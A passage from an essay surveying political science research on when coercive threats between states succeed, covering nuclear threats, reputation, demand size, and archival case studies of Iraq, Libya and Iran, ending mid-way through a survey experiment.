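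The political scientist Matthew Kroenig objected that the data had to be flawed, because they implied that conventional military power does not matter either. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that bargaining models predict this result, since stronger states make larger demands. The Duck of Minerva post agreed but argued that the same reasoning undercuts Sechser and Fuhrmann's conclusion about nuclear weapons. If conventional power can be valuable without raising the success rate, so can a nuclear arsenal. Separating territorial demands from policy demands does not solve this problem, because territorial demands also vary in size, from a village to a whole province.

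Other researchers have found that nuclear weapons do help. *Compelling with the Bomb*, an early draft of a later article by Downes and Glaser, summarises two of the main studies. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal examined 36 crises involving at least one nuclear-armed state and found that a state was more likely to prevail if it had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not. This advantage shrank or disappeared if both had them. Kroenig examined 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. The explanation offered for these results is that a state will run greater risks if it can do more damage than it would suffer.

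Both studies used the International Crisis Behavior data, so a state counted as prevailing in a crisis may have won a war, or won without demanding anything. Downes and Glaser also found that few of the cases involved a nuclear threat in support of a demand: 6 percent of Beardsley and Asal's and 17 percent of Kroenig's. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's study, only 12 percent of the threats by nuclear-armed states did. All three studies therefore mostly test whether having nuclear weapons helps, rather than whether nuclear threats work. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge this, and say they included the other cases to test the common belief that nuclear weapons influence every dispute.

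### When nuclear threats have worked

Downes and Glaser instead looked for every case since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use nuclear weapons if refused. They found ten such threats and counted three as successes: American threats to keep bombing Japan after Hiroshima in 1945 and over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. They do not say that the nuclear threat was the only reason the target gave in.

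A success rate of 30 percent means little with only ten cases. Downes and Glaser say that two of the seven failures barely qualify as nuclear threats. In one, President Nixon put nuclear forces on alert in October 1969, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to settle. He wanted the Soviets to notice the alert without the American public noticing, so he kept it small. That made it look like a bluff, and Soviet leaders could not tell what it was for. Leaving out both cases would raise the success rate to three in eight, or 37.5 percent.

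The count of successes also depends on why the target complied. Sechser counts the Soviet threats during the Suez crisis as successes because Britain and France withdrew, but Downes and Glaser count them as failures because the two countries very probably withdrew for other reasons.

In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), Downes and Glaser examine when nuclear threats succeed and argue that both camps have paid too little attention to selection. A crisis usually escalates in steps, and the less committed side can drop out at each one. If both sides remain when one makes a nuclear threat, each probably cares a great deal and thinks it can win. Their arsenals and interests have already influenced their decisions to stay, so those factors no longer predict which side will give way. The outcome depends on what each side does next to show its resolve.

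The 1969 border crisis between the Soviet Union and China is the main example. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, but China did not return to border talks. In August, Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a strike on the real facilities, and this time China agreed to talk. The two arsenals had not changed much in two months, but the second threat was much more explicit.

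A nuclear threat can also take the target by surprise. Japan did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb, so it could not take one into account when deciding to keep fighting. Nikita Khrushchev knew about American nuclear weapons but expected to install the missiles in Cuba before anyone noticed. In such cases the target had no chance to back down earlier, so Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to help the coercer. Unlike Kroenig, they do not expect extra warheads to help when both sides can already destroy each other.

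Their theory fits the few successes, but there are too few to test it properly. Only one of the ten threats came at the end of a long series of escalating steps. Downes and Glaser explain that cases are rare because a nuclear threat is most believable when a state has a great deal at stake and cannot get what it wants with conventional forces. The states that make most compellent threats tend to have strong conventional forces and less at stake.

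### Shows of force and American signals

The widest gap in Sechser's table is between threats with and without a show of force, such as a mobilisation of troops or a conspicuous military exercise. These are costly, so the result fits the idea that costly signals make threats more believable. Sechser contrasts it with his finding that democracies had no advantage, and doubts that tying hands through public threats works better than sinking costs through military preparations. The contrast is not a clean test, because mobilising troops both ties hands and sinks costs to some extent.

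Another possible explanation is that many of the 48 threats without a show of force were half-hearted, and would have failed even if the coercer had sent some ships. A government that is bluffing, or that cares little about the dispute, has less reason to pay for a mobilisation. Sechser's data also record only whether there was a show of force, so a brief exercise counts the same as months of preparation for war.

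In the Stanford honours thesis *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, Glick-Unterman (2020) examined how the cost of a signal relates to its success. Glick-Unterman went through more than 124,000 archival documents to list every verbal threat by an American president and every American military mobilisation meant to compel another state since 1970, about when the Soviet nuclear arsenal caught up with the American one.

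In the American record, beyond a certain point, costlier signals went with a lower chance that the target would give in. If costlier signals were more convincing, that chance should have risen with the cost. Glick-Unterman also concludes that the results call into question common claims about tying hands, sinking costs, reputation and assurances.

Case studies of the months before the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 Iraq War suggest that the order of events explains the pattern. Presidents tend to start with cheaper signals and turn to very expensive ones when those have failed. By then, the targets most likely to give in have already done so, so expensive signals could fail more often even if they don't make threats less effective. A large deployment late in a crisis may also have other purposes, such as preparing to fight or convincing other countries that war is a last resort.

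Glick-Unterman's results do not necessarily contradict Sechser's, because some show of force may help a threat while a massive one usually comes too late. The thesis covers only one country, which was stronger than nearly all its targets, so its results may not apply to more evenly matched states. Still, it weakens the argument that a coercer can make a failing threat succeed simply by spending more on it.

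### Threats since 2001

Nobody appears to have extended Sechser's list beyond 2001, so it ends before armed forces began to use modern AI to find and strike targets. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) describes a dataset that includes later data, covering 1816 to 2014, but it records confrontations between states, which need not include a demand. Researchers at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs have compiled a 257-page index of Russian statements about nuclear threats, and of other countries' responses, up to June 2023. Perkovich (2026), who describes the index, notes that some commentators blame these threats for deterring Western governments from helping Ukraine win. If they are right, the threats worked as deterrence, and their success is little evidence about compellence.

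The latest nuclear compellent threat on Downes and Glaser's list is India's in the crisis of 2001–02, when it demanded that Pakistan stop supporting cross-border terrorism and hand over 20 wanted men. They count it as a failure because Pakistan complied only minimally and briefly. Their search for nuclear threats continues past 2001, but they classify the threats that North Korea and the United States exchanged in 2017 as deterrent.

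## Statistical evidence on reputation and the size of the demand

Comparing military spending or nuclear weapons mainly shows what the coercer could do to the target. In the bargaining model, the outcome also depends on what each side has learned from the other's past behaviour and on how much the coercer demands.

The reputations of both the coercer and the target can affect whether a threat succeeds. A target may believe a threat because the coercer carried out earlier ones, or it may refuse a demand it would otherwise accept because it doesn't want to become known as a state that gives in. Statistical studies provide more evidence about the second effect than the first.

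### Whether targets resist to protect their reputations

In the 2010 article on Finland, Sechser used a formal model and a single crisis to support the claim that targets fight to protect their reputations. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) tested the claim on more than 200 compellent threats. If the claim is right, targets should give in more often to a coercer that would find it hard to make another demand later.

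Sechser found that coercers with less ability to make new challenges got their way more often. A distant state with few ships, for example, would find it harder to return the following year than a neighbour with a large army would.

This may partly explain why strong states' threats fail so often. An army based just across the border makes refusing more dangerous, but it also makes complying more dangerous, because the coercer could use the same army to back its next demand.

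Other explanations are possible. A coercer that cannot easily return may ask for less in the first place, and a distant coercer may want things that matter less to the target than the land a neighbour would want. Glick-Unterman's study of American threats since 1970 also casts doubt on theories about assurances. But the United States made all of those threats, and its ability to come back for more probably varied much less than it did among Sechser's many coercers.

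### Whether backing down invites challenges

Before Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, concluded that Britain would not fight for them. He reasoned that since the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain had always made a deal in the end, most recently over Rhodesia.

*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2015) uses this case to explain why several earlier researchers found so little evidence that reputation matters. They had mostly studied how leaders reasoned during crises, but the Argentines discussed Britain's record before the invasion. Once the crisis began, they only repeated that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, so a study of the crisis alone would miss where that belief came from.

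Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore looked at how often states face new disputes. For each pair of countries in each year between 1816 and 2001, they recorded whether one had started a militarised dispute with the other. They tracked which state started it because a state that has backed down may pick a fight to restore its reputation. An earlier study by Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic had found that long-standing rivals do this.

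A country got a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it used force and won. Other outcomes did not count, because observers could read them either way. Egypt lost the 1973 war with Israel, for instance, but showed resolve by fighting a stronger opponent. Each reputation score started at 1 in the year after the dispute and fell by 0.1 a year until it reached zero.

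The statistical model also took account of military and economic strength, distance, alliances and political systems. It included the number of recent disputes each potential target had been in, since a country that is often in disputes has more chances both to yield and to face a challenge. The main results were:

| Potential target's record | Compared with a country that | Chance of a new challenge |
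|---|---|---|
| Yielded last year | had not yielded in ten years | More than twice as high |
| Yielded last year, leaving out challenges by the state it yielded to | had not yielded in ten years | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year | had not yielded over territory in ten years | More than 15 times as high (challenges over territory only) |
| Had not fought and won in ten years | fought and won last year | 50% higher |

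Other states evidently notice when a country backs down, though this seems to influence the state it yielded to more. Yielding over something other than territory had a much smaller effect on later territorial challenges than yielding over territory did, and the smaller effect could have been due to chance. Replacing the leader who had yielded made no measurable difference.

The finding about yielding held up when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a different crisis dataset, and when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. The second check rules out lasting differences between countries as the explanation, but not temporary ones. For example, a government whose army is in disarray may yield this year and attract a challenge next year, both because of the disarray. The evidence that winning protects a country from challenges is weaker, because the effect appears only when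 the model accounts for how many disputes the country has been in.

This study is more about deterrence than compellence, because a good reputation works here when nobody starts a dispute, and few militarised disputes contain an explicit demand. The results therefore do not show that a coercer with a record of carrying out its threats gets more compliance. They are more relevant to the target, because they suggest that a government has some reason to fear that giving in will bring more trouble.

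In several studies of deterrence, Paul Huth and colleagues found that states that had been conciliatory in one crisis did worse in later dealings with the same opponent. But as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out, those studies often found that past bullying hurt states too. Bullying may give a state a reputation for resolve but damage its reputation for restraint, so these findings don't imply that a state should always be as tough as possible.

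Later work suggests that states also use threats to find out how resolved an opponent is. Long-standing rivals have usually clashed so often that each knows roughly what the other will put up with, but a change of leader, a shift in relative power or a new rivalry with a third state can make that knowledge out of date. Using Sechser's data, *Rivalry, Uncertainty, and Militarized Compellent Threats* (Atkinson, Jackson and Williford, 2021) found that rivals were most likely to make compellent threats under this kind of uncertainty.

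They give the example of Pakistan, which started a war over Kashmir in 1965 partly because it doubted that India could or would defend the territory after losing to China in 1962. Their study is about when states make threats, not whether the threats succeed. Still, if coercers tend to make threats when they are least sure of the target's resolve, that is also when, according to the bargaining model, the risk of demanding too much is greatest.

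### Demands that targets refuse

Some demands may be harder to accept than others, whatever the reputations involved. Sechser reports how common each type of demand is, but not how often each succeeds.

Allen and Fordham (2011), in *From Melos to Baghdad*, used the older data on disputes and crises to ask why weak states refuse demands from much stronger ones. They tested four explanations:

- The weak state may doubt that the threat is real.
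- It may expect to make an occupation too costly through guerrilla war.
- It may value its sovereignty or territory so highly that it would rather lose a war than give them up.
- Its political institutions may make it difficult to change the policy in question.

The results supported the first and third explanations. *Why Weak States Refuse Powerful Demands*, a summary of the study, reports that weak states resisted more often when the threat looked less credible and when the dispute involved sovereignty or territory. Most cases in these datasets contain no compellent threat, so the study is better evidence about resistance in disputes generally than about responses to explicit demands.

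Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* looks more closely at what the United States demanded. It lists 30 crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. The United States achieved its main goals in 20 of them, sometimes by war. When it tried using threats alone, it failed 13 times out of 19.

Haun argues that weak states refuse when conceding would endanger the state or its rulers. A state that hands over part of its homeland, or lets a foreign power choose its government, gives up some of its sovereignty. Even a smaller concession can make rulers look weak and encourage a coup or revolt.

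In September 1970, Syria gave way and withdrew the ground forces it had sent into Jordan. Retreat did not threaten its survival, but a battle with the Israeli air force might have. Saddam Hussein faced a very different demand in March 2003, when President George W. Bush told him to leave Iraq, and he refused.

Threats have sometimes succeeded even when the demand was for homeland territory or the removal of a regime. Haun notes that Germany obtained homeland territory from Czechoslovakia by coercion, as the Soviet Union did from the Baltic states. Sechser counts the American threat that removed the Trujillo regime in the Dominican Republic in 1961 as a success.

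In Haun's account, the target mainly fears what it would lose by making this concession, while in Sechser's it mainly fears what the coercer may do next. Haun uses case histories from Iraq, Serbia and Libya to argue that the target's concern for its survival better explains its decisions.

The two fears are hard to separate, because a government that gives up a fortified border is worse off now and easier to threaten later. Haun still advises American leaders to work through international institutions, bring third parties into negotiations and carry out agreements in stages. These steps make sense mainly if weak states also worry about later threats.

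A demand may also be too large because the coercer wants a refusal. According to Haun, the White House feared in January 1991 that Saddam Hussein would comply at the last minute and so keep both his power and the Republican Guard, his best troops. If a government sets its terms so that the target will refuse, a refusal does not show that it misjudged how much the target would accept.

### Why the size of a demand is hard to measure

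Unlike demands in the bargaining model, real demands have no common unit. Nobody can say how many square miles of territory are worth as much as a lower tariff or a minister's resignation.

Sorting demands by type does not solve the problem. In Sechser's data, policy demands include cutting tariffs, admitting weapons inspectors and treating an ethnic group differently. Territorial demands include both handing over land and withdrawing troops from a disputed area. Most leadership demands concern heads of state, but two are Japanese demands in the 1930s for the resignation of Chinese mayors or provincial leaders. Of the 210 episodes, 73 involve more than one type of demand, so it is hard to attribute their success or failure to one type.

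The terms of a demand can matter as much as the thing demanded. In February 1991, Saddam Hussein accepted a Soviet-brokered plan that gave Iraq 21 days to leave Kuwait and suspended sanctions once it had done so. The United States insisted on a much faster withdrawal. Haun explains that leaving so quickly would have forced Iraq's army to abandon its heavy weapons and defensive positions, exposing the southern border. The American terms were therefore a far larger demand for Saddam, although both plans required Iraq to leave Kuwait.

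Even a good scale would not show what the coercer would otherwise have demanded. The bargaining model implies that coercers demand less of states with a reputation for resolve. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo make the same prediction but say it cannot be tested statistically, because nobody can observe what the same target would have been asked for if its past had been different. They could count only how often new disputes began.

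A large demand may also make a threat more believable. In Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, a state can ask for everything it wants or for a compromise. Asking for everything risks leaving it with less than the compromise it could have had. A state that cares only moderately about the dispute won't take that risk, so a large demand is evidence that the coercer cares a great deal.

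A larger demand could therefore make a target more likely to believe the threat but also give it more reason to refuse. These two effects might cancel out, so a study could find no link between the size of demands and their success even if size matters.

### Taking territory without asking

A state that wants land can also seize it by fait accompli, without making a demand first, as Russia did in Crimea in 2014.

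States have gained territory far more often by seizing it than by making threats. *States Win Territory by Fait Accompli, Not Coercive Threats*, a summary of a 2017 article by the political scientist Dan Altman, reports that states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times from 1918 to 2016, while only 13 publicly declared threats led another state to hand territory over.

These totals count only successes, so comparing how well the two methods work would also require knowing how many seizures and how many threats failed. Sechser's 123 episodes with territorial demands cannot supply the missing number of threats, because they include demands for troops to withdraw, which need not transfer any land. Altman's totals also do not weight gains by size, so a small island counts as much as a province.

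Still, the gap is wide enough to matter for theories of coercion. Many bargaining models start with a demand, but a state that can seize the land it wants may have little reason to make one, because a demand warns the target and gives it time to prepare. After seizing the land, the state only has to deter its opponent from trying to take it back.

If states seize land when that looks easy, the territorial threats they do make may mostly concern land that would be hard to seize. This may be another selection effect that lowers the success rate of threats.

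The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) describes a newer book in which Altman examines 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. More recently, they have tended to seize a small area and then try to avoid a war. This approach is still risky, and many wars since 1945 began when a state wrongly believed it could get away with it, as Argentina did in the Falklands.

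Seizure, like other uses of brute force, cannot replace threats when the coercer needs the target's cooperation. For example, a government that wants a neighbour to change its tariffs or admit weapons inspectors usually has to make a demand.

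## What case studies and archives show about why targets resist

In October 1962, the Soviet Union agreed to take its missiles out of Cuba. A dataset can record this as a successful threat, but not why Nikita Khrushchev gave way. For 25 years, American officials described the crisis as a contest of nerve that Khrushchev lost, and hid President Kennedy's offer to remove American missiles from Turkey in return. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali later found in Russian archives that, even without that trade, Khrushchev had been preparing to accept Kennedy's letter of 27 October, which promised that the United States would not invade Cuba. The political scientist Reid Pauly concludes in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the last chapter of *The Art of Coercion* (2025), that this promise mattered more than the missiles in Turkey.

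Records of private discussions can show why a leader gave in to a threat or resisted it. But even in private, leaders sometimes say things to influence their listeners, so it matters who was speaking to whom.

### Conditions that favour success

Alexander George and William Simons compared seven American attempts at coercion in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), including those against Japan before Pearl Harbor, the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis, and Iraq over Kuwait. They studied only attempts to make an opponent stop or undo something it had started, which excludes cases like Stalin's demands on Finland.

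George and Simons identified nine conditions that favour success. The coercer should have a clear objective, strong reasons to pursue it, effective leadership, and support both at home and abroad. It should convey urgency and specify the terms that would end the crisis. The target should believe that the coercer cares more about the dispute than it does, and should fear an escalation it could not accept. They gave particular weight to urgency and to the two conditions concerning the target.

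The coalition against Iraq seemed to meet most of these conditions in January 1991 but still had to fight. George and Simons did not claim that their conditions guaranteed success, or say how much each one mattered. Their list is therefore more useful to a government checking its plans than to a researcher trying to predict an outcome.

Robert Art and Patrick Cronin edited a later collection of case studies, *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003). Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) report in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that none of its 15 prominent American cases was a complete success, and that failures outnumbered qualified successes. That record is much worse than the one in Sechser's data, but threats that work quickly and quietly are less likely to become prominent cases.

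### Whether leaders judge threats by past behaviour

Governments often say they must carry out a threat because nobody will believe the next one if they don't. Daryl Press tested this against a simpler idea, that leaders judge a threat only by whether the opponent has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to.

In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), Press examined how German leaders judged Britain and France in the late 1930s. He found that they believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured those countries, and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany. If past behaviour decided credibility, German leaders would instead have doubted the threats because of retreats such as Munich in September 1938, when Britain and France agreed to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia.

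Many German officials feared a war in 1938. Franz Halder, then chief of the army's general staff, told Allied interrogators after the war that Germany had 21 divisions then and the Czechs had 45, behind a fortified belt. Time reported that he also described a plan by senior officers to arrest Hitler. As a captive, Halder had good reason to stress his opposition to Hitler, but other officials also warned that aggression could start a wider war. According to a Jewish Foundation for the Righteous review of Benjamin Carter Hett's history of the period, they thought Germany would probably lose such a war.

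On 22 August 1939, Hitler told his commanders at the Obersalzberg why he was confident enough to attack Poland, but the surviving records of the speech conflict. The Nuremberg tribunal did not use the version obtained by the American journalist Louis Lochner as evidence because it was considered unreliable, as Consider the Source New York notes. In that version, reproduced by Fordham University, Hitler calls the British and French leaders "poor worms" he had met at Munich and predicts that they will be "too cowardly to attack". If accurate, these remarks would be clear evidence that Munich had damaged the leaders' reputations.

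In a record that prosecutors did use, Hitler also calls his enemies worms and says he saw them at Munich, but the record gives more space to their military weakness. He said that Britain could send only a few divisions to the continent and had barely begun to build up its air defences, and that a blockade would fail because Germany could get supplies from the east.

Much of Hitler's argument concerns military power, which Press can cite in his favor, but a critic can cite the remark about Munich. Neither can be sure which consideration moved Hitler, because he was trying to reassure his commanders and would have used any argument that helped. The British and French threats were also deterrent.

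Press's other main case, the dispute over Berlin, is closer to compellence. Khrushchev began it with a speech on 10 November 1958, when NATO was about to station nuclear-armed missiles in West Germany (George and Smoke 1974, *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959*). He soon gave the Western powers six months to agree to end their military presence in West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. In June 1961, he told Kennedy in Vienna that the matter had to be settled by December.

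In the doctoral thesis *What causes credibility?* (2001), Press used American and British archives to follow how officials judged these threats. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down between 1958 and 1962, yet officials took its threats more seriously over time as its power grew. The same officials worried constantly about their own reputation. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy both thought American credibility was at stake in Berlin, according to the National Security Archive's *The Berlin Crisis*.

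Soviet credibility rose, but it might have risen even faster without the bluffs. The case also shows how little credibility can achieve by itself. American and British leaders increasingly believed that Khrushchev might act, but they still refused to leave Berlin.

Jonathan Mercer reached a similar conclusion about reputation in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), which examines crises before the First World War. Mercer argues that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. They call an opponent stubborn when it stands firm, but assume it had no choice when it backs down. A coercer that abandons a threat therefore need not look weak to the target.

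If Mercer is right, a reputation for restraint should be especially hard to earn. A target may credit circumstances if the coercer spares it after it complies, but will blame the coercer's character if it is punished anyway. Cebul and colleagues nevertheless think states can earn such a reputation, and found support for this in a survey experiment.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's point about the Falklands applies to both Press and Mercer. Leaders may have judged an opponent by its past before the crisis began, so records of the crisis may not show that judgment.

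Press and Mercer also wrote mainly about reputation for resolve. The records contain clearer evidence that targets remember whether a coercer kept its promises.

### Why coercers struggle to promise restraint

Pauly argues that coercers face an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable make their promise of restraint less believable. Moving an army to the border shows that a government can attack, but it may also suggest that the government has already decided to. Cebul and colleagues likewise argue that greater power makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances less credible.

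Some coercers are insincere. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush told the Taliban to hand over Osama bin Laden or share his fate. Bush later explained that exposing the Taliban's defiance would strengthen the case for a military strike.

A sincere coercer may also end up punishing a target that complies, and Pauly gives three reasons. The coercer may have other demands backed by the same punishment. South African leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. Another government, or a faction in the coercer's own country, may want to punish the target even if the coercer doesn't. And the concession itself may reveal something that makes the coercer angrier, for example when a state admits to a weapons programme that nobody knew about.

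During negotiations over the American oil embargo in 1941, Japan offered concessions in late August and early September. The United States responded first with new conditions and then by ending the talks. They resumed in November, and Japan's ambassador was ready to comply, but on 26 November the United States made ten more demands. According to Pauly, Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would stay whatever they did. Their own aims in Asia also pushed them towards war, and Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion fully explains their decision to fight.

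Military threats and sanctions require the coercer to make different promises. During negotiations, it usually hasn't used force yet, so it has to promise not to start. Sanctions are usually already in place, so it has to promise to take action to lift them, which Pauly expects to be harder to believe. In rare cases, complying makes the threat harder to carry out. When Turkey threatened in 2016 to send Syrian refugees into Europe, the European Union agreed to pay for their care in Turkey, which gave Turkey less reason to send them.

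Pauly's explanation differs from Sechser's, in which a target refuses to avoid looking easy to coerce later. Cebul and colleagues think a target may see nothing to gain from giving in, because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does. Such a target can refuse without caring about its reputation.

### Iraq before the 2003 war

Iraq is unusually well documented because coalition forces captured many of Saddam Hussein's official records in 2003, including recordings of meetings with his advisers. Pauly uses these records in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the book's chapter on Iraq.

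The chapter also helps explain why the threat over Kuwait failed. In October 1990, Saddam told a Soviet envoy that leaving Kuwait would not end the American siege of Iraq. On 14 January 1991, the day before the deadline, he told Yemeni officials, "We have no guarantees if we withdraw." He may have said this partly to win better terms, since he was speaking to foreign diplomats.

Saddam's statements to his own advisers after the war are stronger evidence. The Security Council had said it would lift sanctions only if Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Saddam ordered his officials to destroy the weapons but hide how many there had been. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the nuclear programme, told a scientist preparing Iraq's declaration not to mention anything "except the activities that are known already". Iraqi leaders feared that a full confession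 would give the United States a reason to attack.

By August 1991, Saddam was complaining to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Iraq disclosed much more in 1995, but only after Kamil had defected and could reveal it anyway. Between 1996 and 1998, Saddam became convinced that sanctions would never end, and he expelled the inspectors.

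Better outcomes may have been possible. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021), a study based on Iraqi, American and UN records, identifies at least two opportunities after the war to hold Iraq accountable while easing its humanitarian crisis.

By 2002, the United States openly aimed to remove Saddam. He readmitted inspectors that year under the threat of invasion, but he no longer had a weapons programme to give up. The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in 2003 that the Bush administration would not promise that Saddam could stay in power if he disarmed. Days before the invasion, with American troops already in the region, members of the Iraqi elite told visitors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that "nothing you or we can do will stop it."

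Saddam's resistance has other possible explanations besides weak assurances. Pauly accepts that the size of American demands was also an obstacle after 1998. By March 2003, Bush was demanding that Saddam leave the country, which Saddam might have refused even with a perfect guarantee that Iraq would not be attacked. Cebul and colleagues cite evidence that Saddam expected other powers to restrain the United States and keep any attack limited. If he believed that, he may have doubted the threat as well as the assurance.

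### Libya's bargain in 2003

Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq. During the 2004 election campaign, Vice President Dick Cheney noted that Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, had announced the decision five days after American forces captured Saddam Hussein. On this account, Qaddafi gave in because he feared that Libya would be invaded next.

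In *They Will Laugh at Us*, the chapter on Libya, Pauly agrees that the invasion of Iraq made American threats more credible but denies that this was enough to make Qaddafi give up his nuclear programme. Qaddafi already had reason to believe American threats after 1986, when the United States bombed Libya and hit one of his homes, yet he continued the programme. In secret talks in 2003, he was ready to give it up before Saddam's capture. Television footage of Saddam being pulled from a hole made him hesitate, and he came back only after another phone call from his negotiating partners.

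The United States and Britain made their promises to Libya more believable in several ways. From 1998, UN sanctions covered the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, while American sanctions covered the weapons programmes, so Libya could settle one dispute at a time. They kept the 2003 talks secret, which shut out Israeli leaders and American officials who might have wrecked a deal. American and British spies also showed the Libyans how much they already knew about the nuclear programme, which made it less risky to confess. Cebul and colleagues note that Qaddafi repeatedly asked for and received assurances that the United States would not seek to overthrow him.

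Pauly rates American threats against Libya as equally credible and severe in March 2003, when Libya was still refusing, and in December, when it agreed. Only the rating for assurance rises. This comparison is more informative than one between Libya and Iraq, because those two countries faced different demands. By 2003 the United States had stopped demanding a change of government in Libya but was about to impose one in Iraq.

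However, the evidence on Libya is thinner than the evidence on Iraq. Few American documents are available, partly because the negotiators worked without formal written orders, and nobody knows what happened to Libya's government records after its 2011 civil war. Pauly relies heavily on what officials said publicly or told other people, so it is hard to know how much Qaddafi trusted the promise, or whether he would have agreed without Iraq's example.

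### The 2015 agreement with Iran

In 2011, the United States, Britain and their allies intervened in Libya while Qaddafi's forces were fighting an uprising. His government fell, and he died. Pauly considers this a breach of the 2003 assurance, while Cebul and colleagues say only that the United States "arguably" broke its word. The intervening governments said they were protecting civilians, but that did little to keep the promise credible.

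Iran nevertheless accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. Pauly credits similar steps to those that had worked with Libya:

| Why a target may expect punishment anyway | Libya, 2003 | Iran, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The coercer has other demands | UN and American sanctions covered separate disputes | Nuclear sanctions were separate from those over missiles and foreign policy |
| Others may punish it | Secret talks kept opponents out | A new law limited Congress's role, and Israel decided against attacking alone |
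| Confessing may make things worse | Spies shared what they already knew | The coercers already knew much about Iran's past weapons work |

Pauly takes the agreement as evidence that a coercer can overcome a reputation for breaking promises. But the promise lasted only until 2018, when the Trump administration reimposed the sanctions. A law had limited how Congress could interfere, but it did not bind the next president. By 2026 the United States was at war with Iran.

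In 2018, after the American national security adviser John Bolton proposed a "Libya model" for disarming North Korea, the country's state media replied that the United States had persuaded Libya to disarm and then "swallowed it up by force". North Korea had other reasons to keep its weapons, and this statement was meant for foreigners. But the ruling party's newspaper also used Libya as a warning against concessions in an editorial for readers at home. The editorial is at least evidence that North Korea's leaders wanted their own officials to see American promises as worthless.

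### Few cases and disputed outcomes

Pauly counts at least 21 cases of states threatening sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and studies four of the targets in depth. All four were much weaker than their coercers, which were mostly democracies, and all faced several demands at once. Pauly expects assurances to be a particularly serious problem under those conditions. They may matter less when a coercer has one limited demand, or when the two sides are more evenly matched.

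Rating the credibility of an assurance also requires judgement, and a researcher who knows that Libya agreed and Iraq did not may unconsciously read the evidence to fit those outcomes. Ratings made by people who did not know how each crisis ended would be more convincing. A leader who refuses for other reasons may also say that complying would have been pointless, since that sounds better than admitting he wanted to keep his weapons.

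Researchers disagree on how often threats succeed. According to Pauly, estimates of the success rate for American threats include 18, 29 and 31 percent. Long disputes are especially hard to score because a target may refuse one demand and accept another. In *Coercing Saddam Hussein* (1998), the research organisation RAND noted that Saddam often seemed impossible to coerce but had accepted a no-fly zone over southern Iraq and a virtual American protectorate in the north.

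The same report listed his refusal to dismantle his weapons programmes among the failures of coercion. After 2003, captured Iraqi records and the absence of weapons showed that he had destroyed his chemical and biological stocks years earlier. The threat had achieved much of its aim, but the governments making it did not know that.

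## Survey experiments on credibility, resolve and assurances

Iraq resisted American demands in 2003 and Libya gave in, but the two governments differed in far more than the promises they had received. Isolating the effect of a promise would require running the same crisis twice and changing only the promise. Survey experiments imitate this by randomly assigning people to read versions of a crisis description that differ in one detail. With enough readers, the groups are alike on average, so the changed detail explains any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce.

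Survey experiments avoid a problem with the historical data, in which strong states may also demand more. An experimenter can make the coercer stronger without changing the wording of the demand.

However, survey respondents don't risk losing a war or an election. They read a few clear paragraphs, while a cabinet has to interpret contradictory intelligence and private messages from an opponent with reason to lie. Respondents also answer alone, whereas governments often decide in groups. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wayne and colleagues in which groups tended to rate an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did. A survey of individuals may therefore understate how seriously a cabinet would take a threat.

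### A Chinese demand for disputed islands

Cebul and colleagues designed their experiment to measure belief in a threat separately from belief in the assurance that goes with it. In March 2018 they presented a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans with a fictional crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Japanese-administered Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. American experts in the story say China would provoke US forces in the East China Sea to press them to leave.

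The experiment randomly varied two details. Respondents read that either the United States or China had military superiority in the region. They also read that China and Vietnam had settled a dispute over the Paracel Islands in 2020 by dividing them, and that China had since either kept to the deal or pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents then answered three questions as if they were policy advisers:

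- If the United States refused, how likely was China to carry out its threat?
- If the United States gave in, how likely was China to challenge its forces later anyway?
- How should the United States respond? The four answers ran from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. In between, it could reject the demand but ask Japan to concede, either once any conflict arose or only after more than 100 Americans had died.

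The table shows how far each detail moved the average answer, after allowing for differences such as age, education and party.

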